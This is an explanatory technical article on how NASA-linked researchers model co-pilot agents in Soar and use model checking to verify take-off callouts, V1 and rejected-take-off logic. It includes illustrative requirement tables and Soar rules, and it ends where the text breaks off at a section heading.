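# Assuring human-machine teams: formal models of co-pilot agents in take-off and engine-failure procedures

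## The take-off, the two crew roles and what has to be proved

A co-pilot agent is software that performs some of a second pilot's tasks under a human pilot's authority. It reads the airspeed, makes the spoken announcements that pace a take-off and responds to events such as an engine failure. Researchers at NASA, the Florida Institute of Technology and the avionics company Collins Aerospace wrote such agents as if-then rules in Soar, a software architecture modelled on human cognition. They then used model checking, which automatically searches all the behaviours of a simplified model, to find out whether the agents do what the procedures require.

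Take-off is a natural test case because airlines script it almost word for word, it is over quickly, and the crew may have only about a second to make its one major decision, whether to stop or go.

### The crew and its script

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes the standard definitions of the two crew roles in *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017). The pilot flying is whoever controls the aircraft's path at a given moment, in the air or on the ground. The pilot monitoring follows the state of the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. The roles do not depend on rank, so a captain may monitor while the first officer flies. Older papers, including early ones on co-pilot agents, use the term "pilot not flying". The FAA preferred "monitoring" in *AC 120-71A* (2003) because accident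 data and pilots' experience had shown how important it is for the second pilot to monitor the flight.

The two crew members coordinate much of their work through callouts, fixed spoken phrases that report a state and prompt the next step. The table below gives a typical sequence, based on the script for a Falcon 10 business jet in FLYING's *Flight Deck Scripts for Life* and on a sample operations manual, Code7700's *GAC Standard Callouts*. Exact wording varies between operators.

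| Point in the take-off | Pilot flying | Pilot monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Before the roll | Completes the checklist with the other pilot | Completes the checklist with the other pilot |
| Thrust | Advances the thrust levers | Makes final adjustments, watches the engine instruments, reports the power |
| First airspeed reading | Keeps the aircraft straight | Calls "Airspeed alive" |
| 80 knots | Compares the other airspeed indicator and answers | Calls "80 knots" |
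| V1 | Takes the hand off the thrust levers | Calls "V1" |
| Rotation speed | Raises the nose | Calls "Rotate" |
| Climb | Orders "Gear up" | Calls "Positive rate", then raises the landing gear on the order |

Rotation speed is the speed at which the pilot makes a control input to lift the aircraft off the runway (FAA Safety Briefing, *V Speed Review*, 2015).

At the 80-knot callout, the pilot monitoring reads the speed from one indicator and the pilot flying must reply promptly, according to *Rejected Takeoff*, an article in the online aviation-safety reference SKYbrary. The exchange confirms that both indicators agree and that the pilot flying is still conscious and responding. The callout also marks the change from low speed, when a crew may stop for quite minor problems, to high speed, when operators usually reserve a stop for major ones such as an engine failure or a fire.

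Some take-off accidents have involved missing speed callouts. The FAA's *Pilot Guide to Takeoff Safety* describes a take-off on a wet 7,000-foot runway in which the first officer had trouble keeping the aircraft straight. The cockpit voice recorder contained no speed callouts. The captain abandoned the take-off 5 knots above V1, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway and broke apart against piers in a river, killing two people. The missing callouts were not the whole cause, since other things had gone wrong too, including rudder trim that was set fully to the left. But the guide lists missing airspeed calls by the captain as a frequently cited factor in accidents where the first officer was flying, and it suggests automated "V1" and "Engine Failure" calls as one remedy.

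### V1 and the rejected take-off

When an engine fails on the runway, the crew can either stop on the remaining runway, which is called a rejected take-off, or continue with the remaining thrust. V1 is the speed that separates the two options.

*Abbreviations and symbols* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines V1 in two parts. V1 is the highest speed at which the pilot must take the first stopping action, such as applying the brakes or reducing thrust, to stop within the accelerate-stop distance. It is also the lowest speed at which the pilot can continue the take-off after an engine failure and still reach the required height within the take-off distance.

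The accelerate-stop distance is a sum. For an engine failure on a dry runway, the Code of Federal Regulations, in *Accelerate-stop distance* (2012), adds together:

- the distance from a standstill, on all engines, to the speed at which the calculation assumes that one engine fails;
- the distance from there to the highest speed of the rejected take-off, with the pilot's first stopping action at V1;
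- the distance from that highest speed to a full stop.

At least one second separates the assumed failure from V1, which gives the pilot time to recognise what has happened. Manufacturers then add an allowance for the change from accelerating to braking, which in more recent certification programmes equals the distance the aircraft covers in two seconds. The published stopping distance is 400 to 600 feet longer than test pilots needed, but the extra distance is not meant to give the pilot more time to decide. The FAA calls it misleading to describe V1 as "the decision speed", and a misconception to describe it as the speed for recognising an engine failure, because a pilot who only begins to decide at V1 will start braking above it. Regulators once used a looser definition but dropped it because, according to a column in AeroSafety World (2011), it had caused "a great deal of misunderstanding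 and disagreement". A software rule that treats V1 as the last moment for noticing a failure will likewise call for the stop too late.

A little algebra shows why one speed can serve as both an upper and a lower limit. Let L be the length of a plain runway, and let s(v) be the runway that the aircraft uses to reach speed v on all engines. Let b(v) be the further distance it needs to stop from v. Let g(v) be the further distance it needs to reach a height of 35 feet if an engine has failed just before v. Then:

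- stopping fits on the runway if s(v) + b(v) ≤ L;
- continuing fits if s(v) + g(v) ≤ L.

The first sum grows with v, since a faster aircraft has used more runway and needs more to stop. This sets a highest speed from which the aircraft can stop on the runway. The second sum shrinks as v rises, because a later failure leaves less of the run to complete on reduced thrust. This sets a lowest speed from which the aircraft can continue the take-off. V1 has to lie between these limits. They move closer together as the aircraft gets heavier and meet at a single speed at the greatest weight the runway allows, a condition pilots call a balanced field.

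Every second near V1, a heavy jet covers 200 to 300 feet and gains 3 to 6 knots. If the crew starts to reject the take-off a second or two late, the aircraft needs several hundred more feet to stop, and at the limit weight the runway has none to spare. Continuing when the crew should have stopped is less dangerous. By the FAA's figures, if the engine fails two seconds before V1 and the crew continues, the aircraft is flying when it crosses the end of the runway, though with a thin margin of 15 to 30 feet instead of 35.

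The guide's statistics support this. The guide is part of the *FAA Takeoff Safety Training Aid*, which industry and regulators released in 1993, and its 2004 update covers western-built jets to the end of 2003. The update estimates that crews rejected 143,000 of about 430 million take-offs, roughly one in 3,000, and counts 97 rejections in which the aircraft overran the runway in an accident or serious incident. In 55 percent of those 97, the crew started to stop above V1. Only about a fifth of the 97 began with an engine failure or an engine warning, and in roughly half the aircraft could probably have flown. More than three quarters of all rejections began at 80 knots or less, and these almost never led to an accident.

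The rule of thumb is therefore to stop if an engine fails below V1 and continue if it fails above V1. The FAA advises against stopping after V1 unless the pilot has reason to conclude that the aircraft is unsafe or unable to fly. OPSGROUP's *Rejected take-offs aren't new* cites such a case, a 2017 accident in which the pilots of an MD-83 airliner were right to reject the take-off above V1.

### What the software takes over

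In the published take-off design, the co-pilot agent is the pilot monitoring. It receives airspeed and other flight data, makes the callouts through a speech synthesiser, monitors the procedure for signs of trouble and can do the kind of secondary tasks a human co-pilot does. If an engine fails between 80 knots and V1, the agent switches to the rejected take-off procedure. The callouts have to follow the human script closely because the pilot flying takes each one as the cue for the next action.

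The human pilot keeps the primary flight controls, final authority over the decision to stop or continue, and responsibility for the flight. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a NASA-led paper of 2025 by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, defines an authority–responsibility mismatch as a case where one party may perform a task and another answers for the result. The responsible party then has the extra work of monitoring the one that acts. If the pilot cannot rely on the agent's "V1" call, the pilot must read the airspeed as closely as the agent does, so the agent saves no effort.

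The pilot's need to rely on the agent can be split into two precise requirements: the agent must make the required callouts, and it must never make a dangerous one.

### Model checking on a four-state take-off

A progress property states that something required eventually happens. For the take-off, one such property is that *in every run, the agent eventually calls either V1 or an abandoned take-off*. A safety property states that something forbidden never happens, for example that *the agent never calls for the take-off to be abandoned after it has called V1*. This safety property constrains only the agent, so the captain may still stop after V1 if the aircraft cannot fly.

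An engineer checks such sentences by first reducing the system to states and steps. The following model is illustrative and far smaller than any published one.

| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| Rolling (no callout yet) | Rolling, 80 called |
| 80 called | 80 called, V1 called, Abandoned |
| V1 called | V1 called |
| Abandoned | Abandoned |

A run is an endless sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that begins in Rolling and follows the table. The progress property requires that in every run some sᵢ is V1 called or Abandoned. The safety property requires that no run has an sᵢ that is V1 called followed by an sᵢ₊₁ that is Abandoned.

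A model checker starts from the initial state, lists the states that can follow it, then the states that can follow those, and continues until it finds no new ones. Here it finds four states and seven steps between them. None of the seven steps leads from V1 called to Abandoned, so the safety property holds in every run, however long.

The progress property fails because the table allows the model to stay in Rolling forever. The checker returns that run as a counterexample, a step-by-step behaviour that breaks the property. The engineer then has to work out the cause. The agent may have a defect, or the environment model, which represents the aircraft and its sensors, may be too loose because it permits a take-off roll in which the airspeed never rises. If the engineer adds the assumption that the speed keeps rising until the next callout is due, the two waiting steps disappear and the property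 holds. However, it holds only under that assumption, which a blocked airspeed sensor would violate.

Suppose someone leaves the speed condition out of the engine-failure rule. The table then gains a step from V1 called to Abandoned, and the checker reports the run Rolling, 80 called, V1 called, Abandoned. These four states are enough to show the forbidden callout, and nothing later in the run can repair it. A counterexample showing that a required callout never comes must instead be an endless run, which the checker can write as a path into a loop because the model is finite.

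The progress property requires only that the V1 callout happen eventually, so a callout ten seconds late satisfies it but is useless to the pilot. Designers can therefore add a time limit, such as at most half a second between the aircraft reaching V1 and the callout. The limit makes the requirement a safety property, because a finite period of silence is enough to violate it. Checking it requires a model with clocks.

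Real models have many more states, because each independent yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations. Ten variables give 1,024, and thirty give more than a billion. Model checkers manage this by processing large sets of states at once. The result has the same form at any size, which *Towards Continuous Assurance for Autonomy Software* (Mitra, 2021) describes as either a proof that all behaviours meet the specification or a counterexample that violates it.

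### Why simulated flights are not enough

A flight in a simulator is one run. A single run in which the agent calls for a stop after V1 disproves the safety property, but a run in which it behaves well shows only that this run was harmless.

The number of possible runs grows quickly. The simulator link for the take-off agent refreshed the flight data five times a second, so a take-off roll of 40 seconds (an illustrative figure) contains 200 refreshes. An engine can fail at any of them. If the pilot's reply to the 80-knot callout can also come after any of ten delays, and an airspeed reading can drop out at any of the 200 refreshes, there are 400,000 combinations. Flying them one after another in real time would take about 185 days for a single aircraft weight and a single runway.

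Progress properties raise a further difficulty that more simulator time cannot remove, because every test ends. If the callout has not come by then, the tester cannot tell from the recording whether it would have come later or never. Settling the question takes an argument about all possible continuations, which a search for loops supplies. This mattered in the work on the take-off agent, where the model checker found a counter that could run out of range while the agent waited for something to happen, a fault that had never appeared in the simulator.

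Model checking proves properties only of the model, so it misses anything the model leaves out, such as a sensor fault or a slow pilot. Simulated flights help to find these omissions because they test the agent on flight data that the modeller did not choose.

### The published agents

The take-off agent dates from 2018, when the normal take-off and the engine-failure procedure were written as Soar rules and translated for a model checker. A second agent came out of a project that Collins Aerospace led from February 2021 to March 2023, with the Florida Institute of Technology and the company Soar Technology. Neogi and colleagues describe its setting as short passenger flights between rural areas and a city centre in a large vertical-take-off aircraft such as the AW609, with an airline transport pilot on board. This air-taxi agent helps the pilot deal with an unreliable position sensor and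 an aborted landing.

Between 2023 and 2025 the researchers added learning. Davis, in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, reports a version that learns how early a pilot wants a warning about a doubtful sensor. The team proved each requirement again for this version. Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, extended the idea to satellite, laser and inertial position sensors. In their version the pilot keeps ultimate authority, but the agent does slightly more than assist, because it may switch away from an unreliable sensor by itself if the pilot has not answered within five seconds, subject to a threshold on the size of the error.

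In the latest paper, *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues (2026) used three toy models rather than models of the cockpit. One was an agent that eats when hungry and drinks when thirsty. They translated the models into a model checker's input language by hand, found the work tedious and error-prone, and ran no automated check. Published trials of the co-pilot agents have used flight simulators, mainly the commercial program X-Plane.

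## Turning crew procedures into requirements for the co-pilot agent

Airlines write flight manuals for trained people, so the manuals leave a lot out. A line such as "V1: pilot monitoring calls 'V1'" gives a speed, a speaker and a phrase, but not how late the call may come, which airspeed reading counts, or what happens if the crew has already abandoned the take-off. A human first officer fills these gaps without noticing, but for software, an engineer has to write the missing details down before anyone can check the result.

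In *Formal Assurance for Cooperative Intelligent Autonomous Agents* (2018), Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues started from two such scripts for their take-off agent, one for a normal take-off and one for an engine failure between 80 knots and V1. They took both from a Boeing 737 operating handbook that Continental Airlines issued in November 2002.

### Four steps rewritten

A requirement that a machine can check needs a trigger, an action, a deadline and a responsible agent, who may be a person or a program. The table shows four take-off steps rewritten in this form. The wording and time limits are illustrative and come from neither the handbook nor a published design.

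| Step | Trigger | Action | Deadline | Responsible agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80-knot callout | Airspeed first reaches 80 knots or more during the roll | Announce "80 knots" | 0.5 seconds | Co-pilot agent |
| Reply | The co-pilot agent announces "80 knots" | Compare the other airspeed indicator and answer | 2 seconds | Pilot flying |
| V1 callout | Airspeed first reaches V1 or more, and nobody has called for a stop | Announce "V1" | 0.5 seconds | Co-pilot agent |
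| Engine failure | An engine fails at 80 knots or above and below V1, before the "V1" callout | Call for the take-off to be abandoned | 0.5 seconds | Co-pilot agent |

The phrase "or more" in the triggers matters because the software receives airspeed as a series of separate readings. If the aircraft gains 5 knots a second and a reading arrives every fifth of a second, the speed rises by a whole knot between readings. It can go from 79.6 to 80.6 knots without any reading equalling 80, and a rule that triggers only at exactly 80 knots would then not fire. V1 changes with the aircraft's weight, the runway, the flap setting and the thrust, so the requirement has to refer to the value the crew worked out before take-off. If they enter the wrong value, the agent will act at the wrong speed while still meeting its requirement.

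In the simulator set-up for the take-off agent, flight data arrived every 200 milliseconds and each rule ran within 100 milliseconds. Suppose a callout needs two rules, one to propose it and one to make it. In the worst case, the aircraft reaches V1 just after a reading, so the agent waits 200 milliseconds for the next one and spends another 200 running the rules. This leaves 100 milliseconds of the half-second deadline for the speech synthesiser to start. At the deadline, a heavy jet gaining 3 to 6 knots a second is 1.5 to 3 knots past V1. If the designer wants the pilot to hear the word at V1, the trigger has to be set a few knots lower.

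Copying the manual does the most harm in the engine-failure step. The published design allows a stop for failures up to V1, which is the misreading of V1 that the FAA warns against. Suppose again that the aircraft gains 5 knots a second, the agent takes half a second to call for a stop and the pilot takes one more second to act. The aircraft gains 7.5 knots in that time, or somewhat less because it has lost an engine. If the engine fails 3 knots below V1, the pilot starts to brake up to 4.5 knots above it.

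On these figures, the agent should not call for a stop in the last 7 or 8 knots before V1. The engineer then needs another requirement for those speeds, such as having the agent announce the failure without calling for a stop.

The reply in the second row is expected from the human pilot, so engineers can write it down as a formal assumption but cannot program it.

### Why the agent still has to speak

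Without spoken cues from the co-pilot agent, the pilot flying would have to read the airspeed indicator while keeping the aircraft straight on the runway. The agent itself could follow the airspeed and move from step to step without speaking.

Callouts also let each crew member find out what the other believes. If the agent announces "80 knots" while the pilot's indicator shows 60, the pilot learns that a sensor is faulty while the aircraft is still slow enough to stop easily. Without the callout, the agent would continue the take-off with the bad reading.

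More callouts are not always better, though. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) is a joint study by the FAA, manufacturers, airlines and pilots of how crews use automated systems. Some airlines had told their pilots to call out every change of autopilot mode, while others found this burdensome and a possible distraction. Observers on normal flights also found that making and cross-checking the required calls did not fully protect crews from confusion about modes. The crews who avoided confusion had thought ahead about what a mode would do, which went beyond what the procedures required. A correct callout from the agent is therefore weak evidence that pilot and agent understand the flight in the same way.

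### What crew training and pilot tests add

Airlines train two-pilot crews to work together, which is called crew resource management. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) drew requirements for the air-taxi agent from this training. They cite a survey in which most pilots agreed that automation should follow its rules, and they built two of them into the agent. One is that a speaker waits for an acknowledgement, to know the message has arrived. The other is that the pilot in command listens to the rest of the crew but has the final say.

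In one scenario, tall buildings make the satellite position unreliable, and the agent detects that it differs from the laser and inertial readings. Under the rules of crew resource management, the agent has to tell the pilot about the sensor and then receive the pilot's decision on whether to use it. The interface therefore needs a warning message and a way to answer it. The researchers also wrote a checkable safety requirement that the agent must not change sensors if the pilot disagrees that the one in use is unreliable. In a second scenario, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad, and the pilot notices the problem first. To cover both scenarios, the researchers had to write requirements for messages in both directions.

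The agent's wait for a reply needs a limit, however. A take-off agent that did nothing after the "80 knots" callout until the pilot replied would never call V1 or warn of an engine failure if the pilot were unconscious. At 5 knots a second, an aircraft with a V1 of 140 knots reaches that speed 12 seconds after the 80-knot callout. The agent has to keep watching the speed and the engines while it waits, and it needs an instruction for when no answer comes. The 2025 sensor agent, for example, may switch sensors by itself after five seconds of silence, which gives up a little of the pilot's final say.

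Requirements can also come from the tests that human pilots take. *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, an undated poster by Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues, uses what it calls the "Practical Training Standards", apparently the FAA's Practical Test Standards, which set out what a candidate must show an examiner. It turns them into statements of the form "the system shall be capable of". For instance, the system should be able to tell whether the aircraft's equipment is working normally, and to recover from lost communications, unusual attitudes and departures from the flight plan.

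These are poor requirements for a model checker because they have no trigger and no deadline. In a pilot's test, the examiner supplies both by choosing the moment and judging the response. The team worked around this by using checklists. Their properties require the agent to start checking within a certain number of execution steps, check every item on the list and finish within a set range of steps. This works well for the equipment check, but recovery from an unusual attitude has no list to complete, so a checkable version would need limits on the aircraft's motion. A pass also means something different for the agent, because an examiner who sees a few manoeuvres can reasonably assume that a trained person will cope with similar ones, while a set of rules may fail on a case only slightly different from the one tested.

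### When one agent acts and another answers

The last column of the table records who performs a step, but not who is responsible for the result. When the agent performs a step for which the pilot is responsible, this authority–responsibility mismatch leaves the pilot with a monitoring task. An engineer can add this task to the table as another row, in which the pilot compares the speed indicator with the agent's callout as the speed approaches V1. The new row makes it clear that the pilot has to do this extra work during the busiest seconds of the take-off.

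How much the pilot has to monitor the automation depends on the details of its design. Neogi and colleagues give the example of an automatic hover mode for electric aircraft that take off vertically. The mode could switch itself on below a certain groundspeed, or it could slow the aircraft at a set rate or towards a set point. Some of these designs would require the pilot to check the displays often, and could make it harder to step in.

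Designers have often divided tasks by listing what humans do better and what machines do better, an approach associated with a 1951 report by the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues. Neogi and colleagues object that such lists treat human ability as fixed regardless of the design, and overlook how one task supports another. They also point out that the report found people to be poor *passive* monitors, though it is commonly read as saying that people are poor monitors in general. A human pilot monitoring who must read speeds aloud has an active job, but becomes a passive monitor if software takes over the reading and the human only watches the software.

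Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer at Penn State, made a similar complaint in a keynote reported in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026). She objected that current designs put responsibility on humans while requiring them to watch for rare failures. In Brinkmann's account of the talk, she wanted automation to tune the radios, run the routine system checks, and call for help when needed.

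Pritchett's group studied monitoring in a simulation of a small-drone service that delivers cookies. According to Neogi and colleagues, the simulation covered one day and included several human and machine agents, five electric vehicles, and 30 missions with 60 flights. Pritchett's group gave one vehicle a degraded battery. If no one noticed, it would eventually depart without enough energy to complete its flight. When one agent had authority for a task and another had responsibility for it, the program generated monitoring actions in basic, full and extended forms. The researchers measured how often each form detected the degraded battery and how often it raised a false alarm.

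None of the forms of monitoring was perfect. Their accuracy varied considerably with who held which information and when the monitoring took place, and all of them increased the agents' workload and the amount of information they had to exchange. Busy agents put monitoring off, sometimes until it was too late to help. In real operations, delayed or skipped checks are easy to miss because they usually have no consequence when everything works.

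The study used computer models as agents, so it cannot show how often a tired or distracted pilot would miss a fault. It does show that monitoring can fail even without tiredness, because the information is in the wrong place or the check comes at the wrong time. Crew resource management addresses part of this problem by making certain checks compulsory. The spoken reply at 80 knots is one of these checks, which is a good reason to keep it as a requirement even though the agent could compare the two indicators electronically.

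*Challenges, Research, and Opportunities for Human–Machine Teaming in Aviation* (Graydon, Holbrook and colleagues, 2025) lists the effects of new divisions of work among the subjects that still need research. For now, an engineer who moves a task from the pilot to the agent has little evidence for predicting how the change will affect the pilot's performance.

### Looking for dangers outside the script

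The take-off script is written for two people, and replacing one of them with software can create hazards that the script doesn't cover. Two teams in the same NASA programme worked on this problem, both starting from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In STPA, analysts model a system as controllers that give commands and receive feedback, then look for ways those commands could lead to an accident.

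The Iowa State team was concerned with what happens before model checking starts. Its main finding, as Neogi and colleagues report it, was that an analysis of a design model cannot be trusted if the model leaves out a dangerous scenario in the first place. The team's method, STPA+, looks for three causes of such omissions:

- **A wrong safety constraint.** In the take-off, this could be the rule that a stop is safe whenever the failure comes before V1.
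- **A process model with too few constraints.** The process model is the controller's picture of what it controls. The agent might, for example, accept a frozen airspeed reading as the true speed.
- **A badly designed controller.** The engine-failure rule might lack its upper speed limit.

The take-off examples are illustrations and do not come from Neogi and colleagues. The analyst corrects the design before passing it to the verification tools. Neogi and colleagues do not report how many errors STPA+ caught or missed, so they offer no measure of how well it works.

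In *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) examine how several controllers share a job. In the usual arrangement they describe, a human sets a goal for an automatic controller, supervises it and intervenes. Human teams also establish roles, change who has authority and help one another to control the same process. They describe the structure of such interactions along seven dimensions and identify nine "collaborative control dynamics": cognitive alignment, lateral coordination, mutually closing control loops, shared authority, transfer of authority, dynamic authority, dynamic hierarchy, dynamic membership and dynamic connectivity.

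They then classified 101 interactions in aerospace systems, some in service and some still in development. All nine dynamics appeared, and the systems still in development tended to have more of them. Most of the examples came from the teaming literature, which probably favours elaborate designs, so the sample does not show how common the dynamics are in aviation as a whole.

STPA-Teaming, the hazard analysis that grew out of this work, first adds the nine dynamics to the model of the controllers, then searches for unsafe combinations of commands. These include gaps, where nobody acts, and overlaps, where two controllers act at once. Because the number of combinations grows quickly, an algorithm groups them at a coarse level and refines the ones that matter. Finally, the analyst looks for causes. The MIT team tried the method on missions shared by a human pilot and uncrewed aircraft, and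 found causes that earlier analyses had not considered systematically.

During take-off, the agent either calls for a stop or does not, and the pilot either stops or continues. These four combinations are few enough to check by hand. Suppose the agent's airspeed reads 3 knots lower than the pilot's. An engine fails and the agent calls for a stop, but the pilot continues because the pilot's indicator has already passed V1. Each is acting correctly on their own indicator. This is a failure of cognitive alignment, and the table lacks a requirement to address it. The agent must report any disagreement between the two airspeeds before V1, not just at 80 knots.

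### When the manual has no page for it

Procedures are a good source of requirements only for situations that someone foresaw. Neogi and colleagues support this point with figures from major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55 percent of these incidents, and in over 45 percent of those cases the crew had no defined checklist or procedure for the malfunction.

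The figures come from the 2013 report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group and rest on very few events. The group reviewed 20 major incidents, so the 55 percent that involved a malfunction is 11 incidents. Neogi and colleagues' wording, "over 45 percent of those", would mean that the crew had no procedure in five of the 11. However, the group calculated its percentages separately for accidents, major incidents and pilots' own reports, so the second figure may be a share of all 20 incidents. In that case about nine crews had no procedure, and if all nine faced a malfunction, they made up more than four fifths of the 11.

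The group also warned that its percentages do not show how often such events occur. It had selected cases that involved control of the flight path or of the aircraft's energy, and the major incidents were by definition events that had not become accidents. Malfunctions were a factor in only 15 percent of the 26 accidents it reviewed. They were also a threat in 20 percent of ordinary flights, where crews usually had a checklist and dealt with them. Designers therefore cannot use these figures to estimate how likely an agent is to meet a failure without a procedure. But such failures do reach airline crews, and crews have survived them by relying on general knowledge and skill. In one of the group's examples, both engines of a British Airways Boeing 777 lost thrust at low height on the approach to Heathrow in 2008, an unprecedented situation. Some interviewees thought that failures without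 a procedure were becoming more common, because modern cockpit systems are so closely connected that manufacturers cannot test every combination.

Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, studied accidents in which the crew prevented the worst outcome. Some of these pilots recognised that a checklist did not quite fit the situation and changed it. Others faced something new and worked out a solution by trial and error while flying. The second pilot also helped by sharing the workload, monitoring the instruments and being available if the other pilot became incapacitated. A co-pilot agent with rules from a manual can take over some of the monitoring and routine work, but those rules do not enable it to notice that a checklist does not fit or to invent a new one.

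An engineer can at least require the agent to tell the pilot, within a set time, when it detects a failure that matches none of its procedures, and to keep making the callouts that still apply. This requirement covers only failures that the agent's sensors can detect.

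## Writing the co-pilot agent as rules

Once a requirement has a trigger and an action, an engineer can write it as an if-then rule. The four rules below cover a take-off with a V1 of 140 knots and a rotation speed of 145 knots. The rules and numbers are illustrative, and simpler than those of any published agent.

1. If the airspeed is 80 knots or more and the agent has made no callout yet, call "80 knots".
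2. If an engine has failed, the airspeed is between 80 and 140 knots and the last callout was "80 knots", call "abandon".
3. If the airspeed is 140 knots or more and the last callout was "80 knots", call "V1".
4. If the airspeed is 145 knots or more and the last callout was "V1", call "rotate".

The agent has to store its last callout. Otherwise rule 1 would match every reading above 80 knots, and the agent would keep repeating "80 knots". The stored callout also prevents the agent from calling for a stop under rule 2 after "V1".

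### From an airspeed reading to a callout

Soar keeps the agent's picture of the current situation in a working memory and its rules in a separate long-term memory. Each entry in working memory consists of an object, an attribute and a value, such as "flight data, airspeed, 81". Every entry must connect, directly or through other entries, to a central object called the state.

Soar fires all matching rules in parallel, whereas many rule systems pick one and run it. The choice in Soar is between operators, which are actions the agent could take next, such as making the V1 callout. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) explains that a rule supplies one piece of knowledge about an operator. One rule may propose the operator, another may compare it with other operators, and a third may carry it out. Engineers therefore usually split a plain if-then rule into a propose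 rule and an apply rule. For the V1 callout, the propose rule contains the conditions and the apply rule makes the callout.

Neogi, Holbrook and colleagues, in *Creating Formal Characterizations of Routine Contingency Management in Commercial Aviation*, divide Soar's decision cycle into five phases. Suppose a reading of 81 knots arrives and the agent has not yet spoken:

1. **Input.** Soar puts the new airspeed into working memory.
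2. **Elaboration.** The propose rule for "80 knots" matches and fires, which makes the callout a candidate. If this causes other rules to match, they fire in a second wave, and the waves continue until no new rule matches.
3. **Decision.** A fixed procedure, the same in every Soar agent, compares the candidates. Here there is only one, so Soar selects it.
4. **Application.** The apply rule fires. It records "80 knots" as the last callout and places the words in the output area of working memory.
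5. **Output.** Soar sends the words to the speech synthesiser, and the next cycle begins.

Soar withdraws a proposal as soon as the conditions behind it stop being true, but it keeps whatever an apply rule writes until another rule removes it. The record of the last callout has to be kept this way because it must outlast the reading that triggered the callout.

Because recorded callouts are permanent, the agent cannot correct a mistaken one. Suppose a faulty sensor reports an engine failure in a single reading at 100 knots. The agent calls "abandon" and records the callout in that same cycle. The next reading shows a healthy engine, but none of the four rules can match any more, so the agent is silent for the rest of the take-off. Requiring the failure to appear in two successive readings would guard against this, but it would delay the callout for a real failure by a fifth of a second.

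### The same rules in Soar's notation

These are the four propose rules, followed by the apply rule for "abandon":

```
sp {propose*call-80
   (state <top> ^last-call none
                ^io.input-link.flightdata.airspeed >= 80)
-->
   (<top> ^operator <op> +)
   (<op> ^name call-80)}

sp {propose*call-abandon
   (state <top> ^last-call eighty
                ^io.input-link.flightdata <data>)
   (<data> ^engine failed
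           ^airspeed { >= 80 <= 140 })
-->
   (<top> ^operator <op> +)
   (<op> ^name call-abandon)}

sp {propose*call-v1
   (state <top> ^last-call eighty
                ^io.input-link.flightdata.airspeed >= 140)
-->
   (<top> ^operator <op> +)
   (<op> ^name call-v1)}

sp {propose*call-rotate
   (state <top> ^last-call v-one
                ^io.input-link.flightdata.airspeed >= 145)
-->
   (<top> ^operator <op> +)
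   (<op> ^name call-rotate)}

sp {apply*call-abandon
   (state <top> ^operator <op>
                ^last-call eighty
                ^io.output-link <out>)
   (<op> ^name call-abandon)
-->
   (<top> ^last-call eighty -)
   (<top> ^last-call abandon)
   (<out> ^speech abandon)}
```

The letters `sp` stand for "Soar production". Conditions come before the arrow and actions after it. Words in angle brackets are variables, and `^` marks an attribute. The plus sign proposes an operator as a candidate, while the minus sign in the last rule deletes the old record. The value for V1 is written `v-one` because Soar labels its own objects with a letter and a number, and the Soar manual advises programmers to avoid names in that form.

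The other three apply rules differ only in the names. Two more rules run once at the start and set `last-call` to `none`, so the four plain rules become ten in Soar.

### How Soar chooses between candidates

When several operators are candidates, Soar relies on preferences, which are statements by rules about how good an operator is. The Soar manual sets out the test in eight steps:

| Step | What Soar does | How the test can end |
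|---|---|---|
| 1. Require | Looks for operators that a rule marks as required | A single required operator wins. Two of them, or one that a rule also prohibits, cause a constraint-failure impasse |
| 2. Acceptable | Lists the operators that rules have put forward | Continues |
| 3. Prohibit | Removes prohibited operators | Continues |
| 4. Reject | Removes rejected operators | A single remaining operator wins. If none remain, there is a no-change impasse |
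| 5. Better or worse | Removes any operator that is worse than another | A single remaining operator wins. If none remain, there is a conflict impasse |
| 6. Best | Keeps only the operators marked "best", if there are any | A single remaining operator wins |
| 7. Worst | Removes the operators marked "worst", unless all of them are | A single remaining operator wins |
| 8. Indifferent | Checks whether rules mark all the remaining operators as equally good | If so, Soar picks one, by default at random. If not, there is a tie impasse |

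The order of the steps can produce an unexpected choice. If one rule marks "V1" as best and another says that "abandon" is better than "V1", Soar selects the call to abandon at step 5, before it processes the "best" mark.

### An engine failure at exactly V1

Suppose the aircraft gains 5 knots a second and the agent receives the airspeed in whole knots five times a second. An engine fails just before the reading of 140. At that reading, the propose rules for "abandon" and "V1" both match because the last callout was "80 knots", the engineer wrote "between 80 and 140" as a range that includes 140, and the V1 rule starts at 140.

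Both rules fire in the same wave, so Soar has two candidates. No rule requires, prohibits or rejects either of them, so both reach step 5. No rule ranks them, so both reach step 8. No rule marks them as equally good either, so the result is a tie and the agent says nothing.

If the aircraft keeps accelerating at the same rate, the next reading is 141 knots. That is outside the range for "abandon", so Soar withdraws that proposal and the agent calls "V1" a fifth of a second late. It never mentions the engine. If the failure slows the acceleration so that the reading stays at 140, the agent stays silent for longer.

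An engineer could break the tie with a preference, but none of the options is good. Marking the two callouts as equally good would make Soar choose randomly between stopping and continuing. Preferring "abandon" would make the agent call "abandon" at V1, when the pilot should already be taking the first stopping action. Preferring "V1" would give the right callout at 140 knots, but the pilot would still hear nothing about the engine.

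Changing the range to *below* 140 is better because the two rules can then never match at the same time. This does not solve the problem of reaction time, however. With the delays assumed earlier, the limit would have to be about 132 knots.

### Conflicts, constraint failures and having nothing to do

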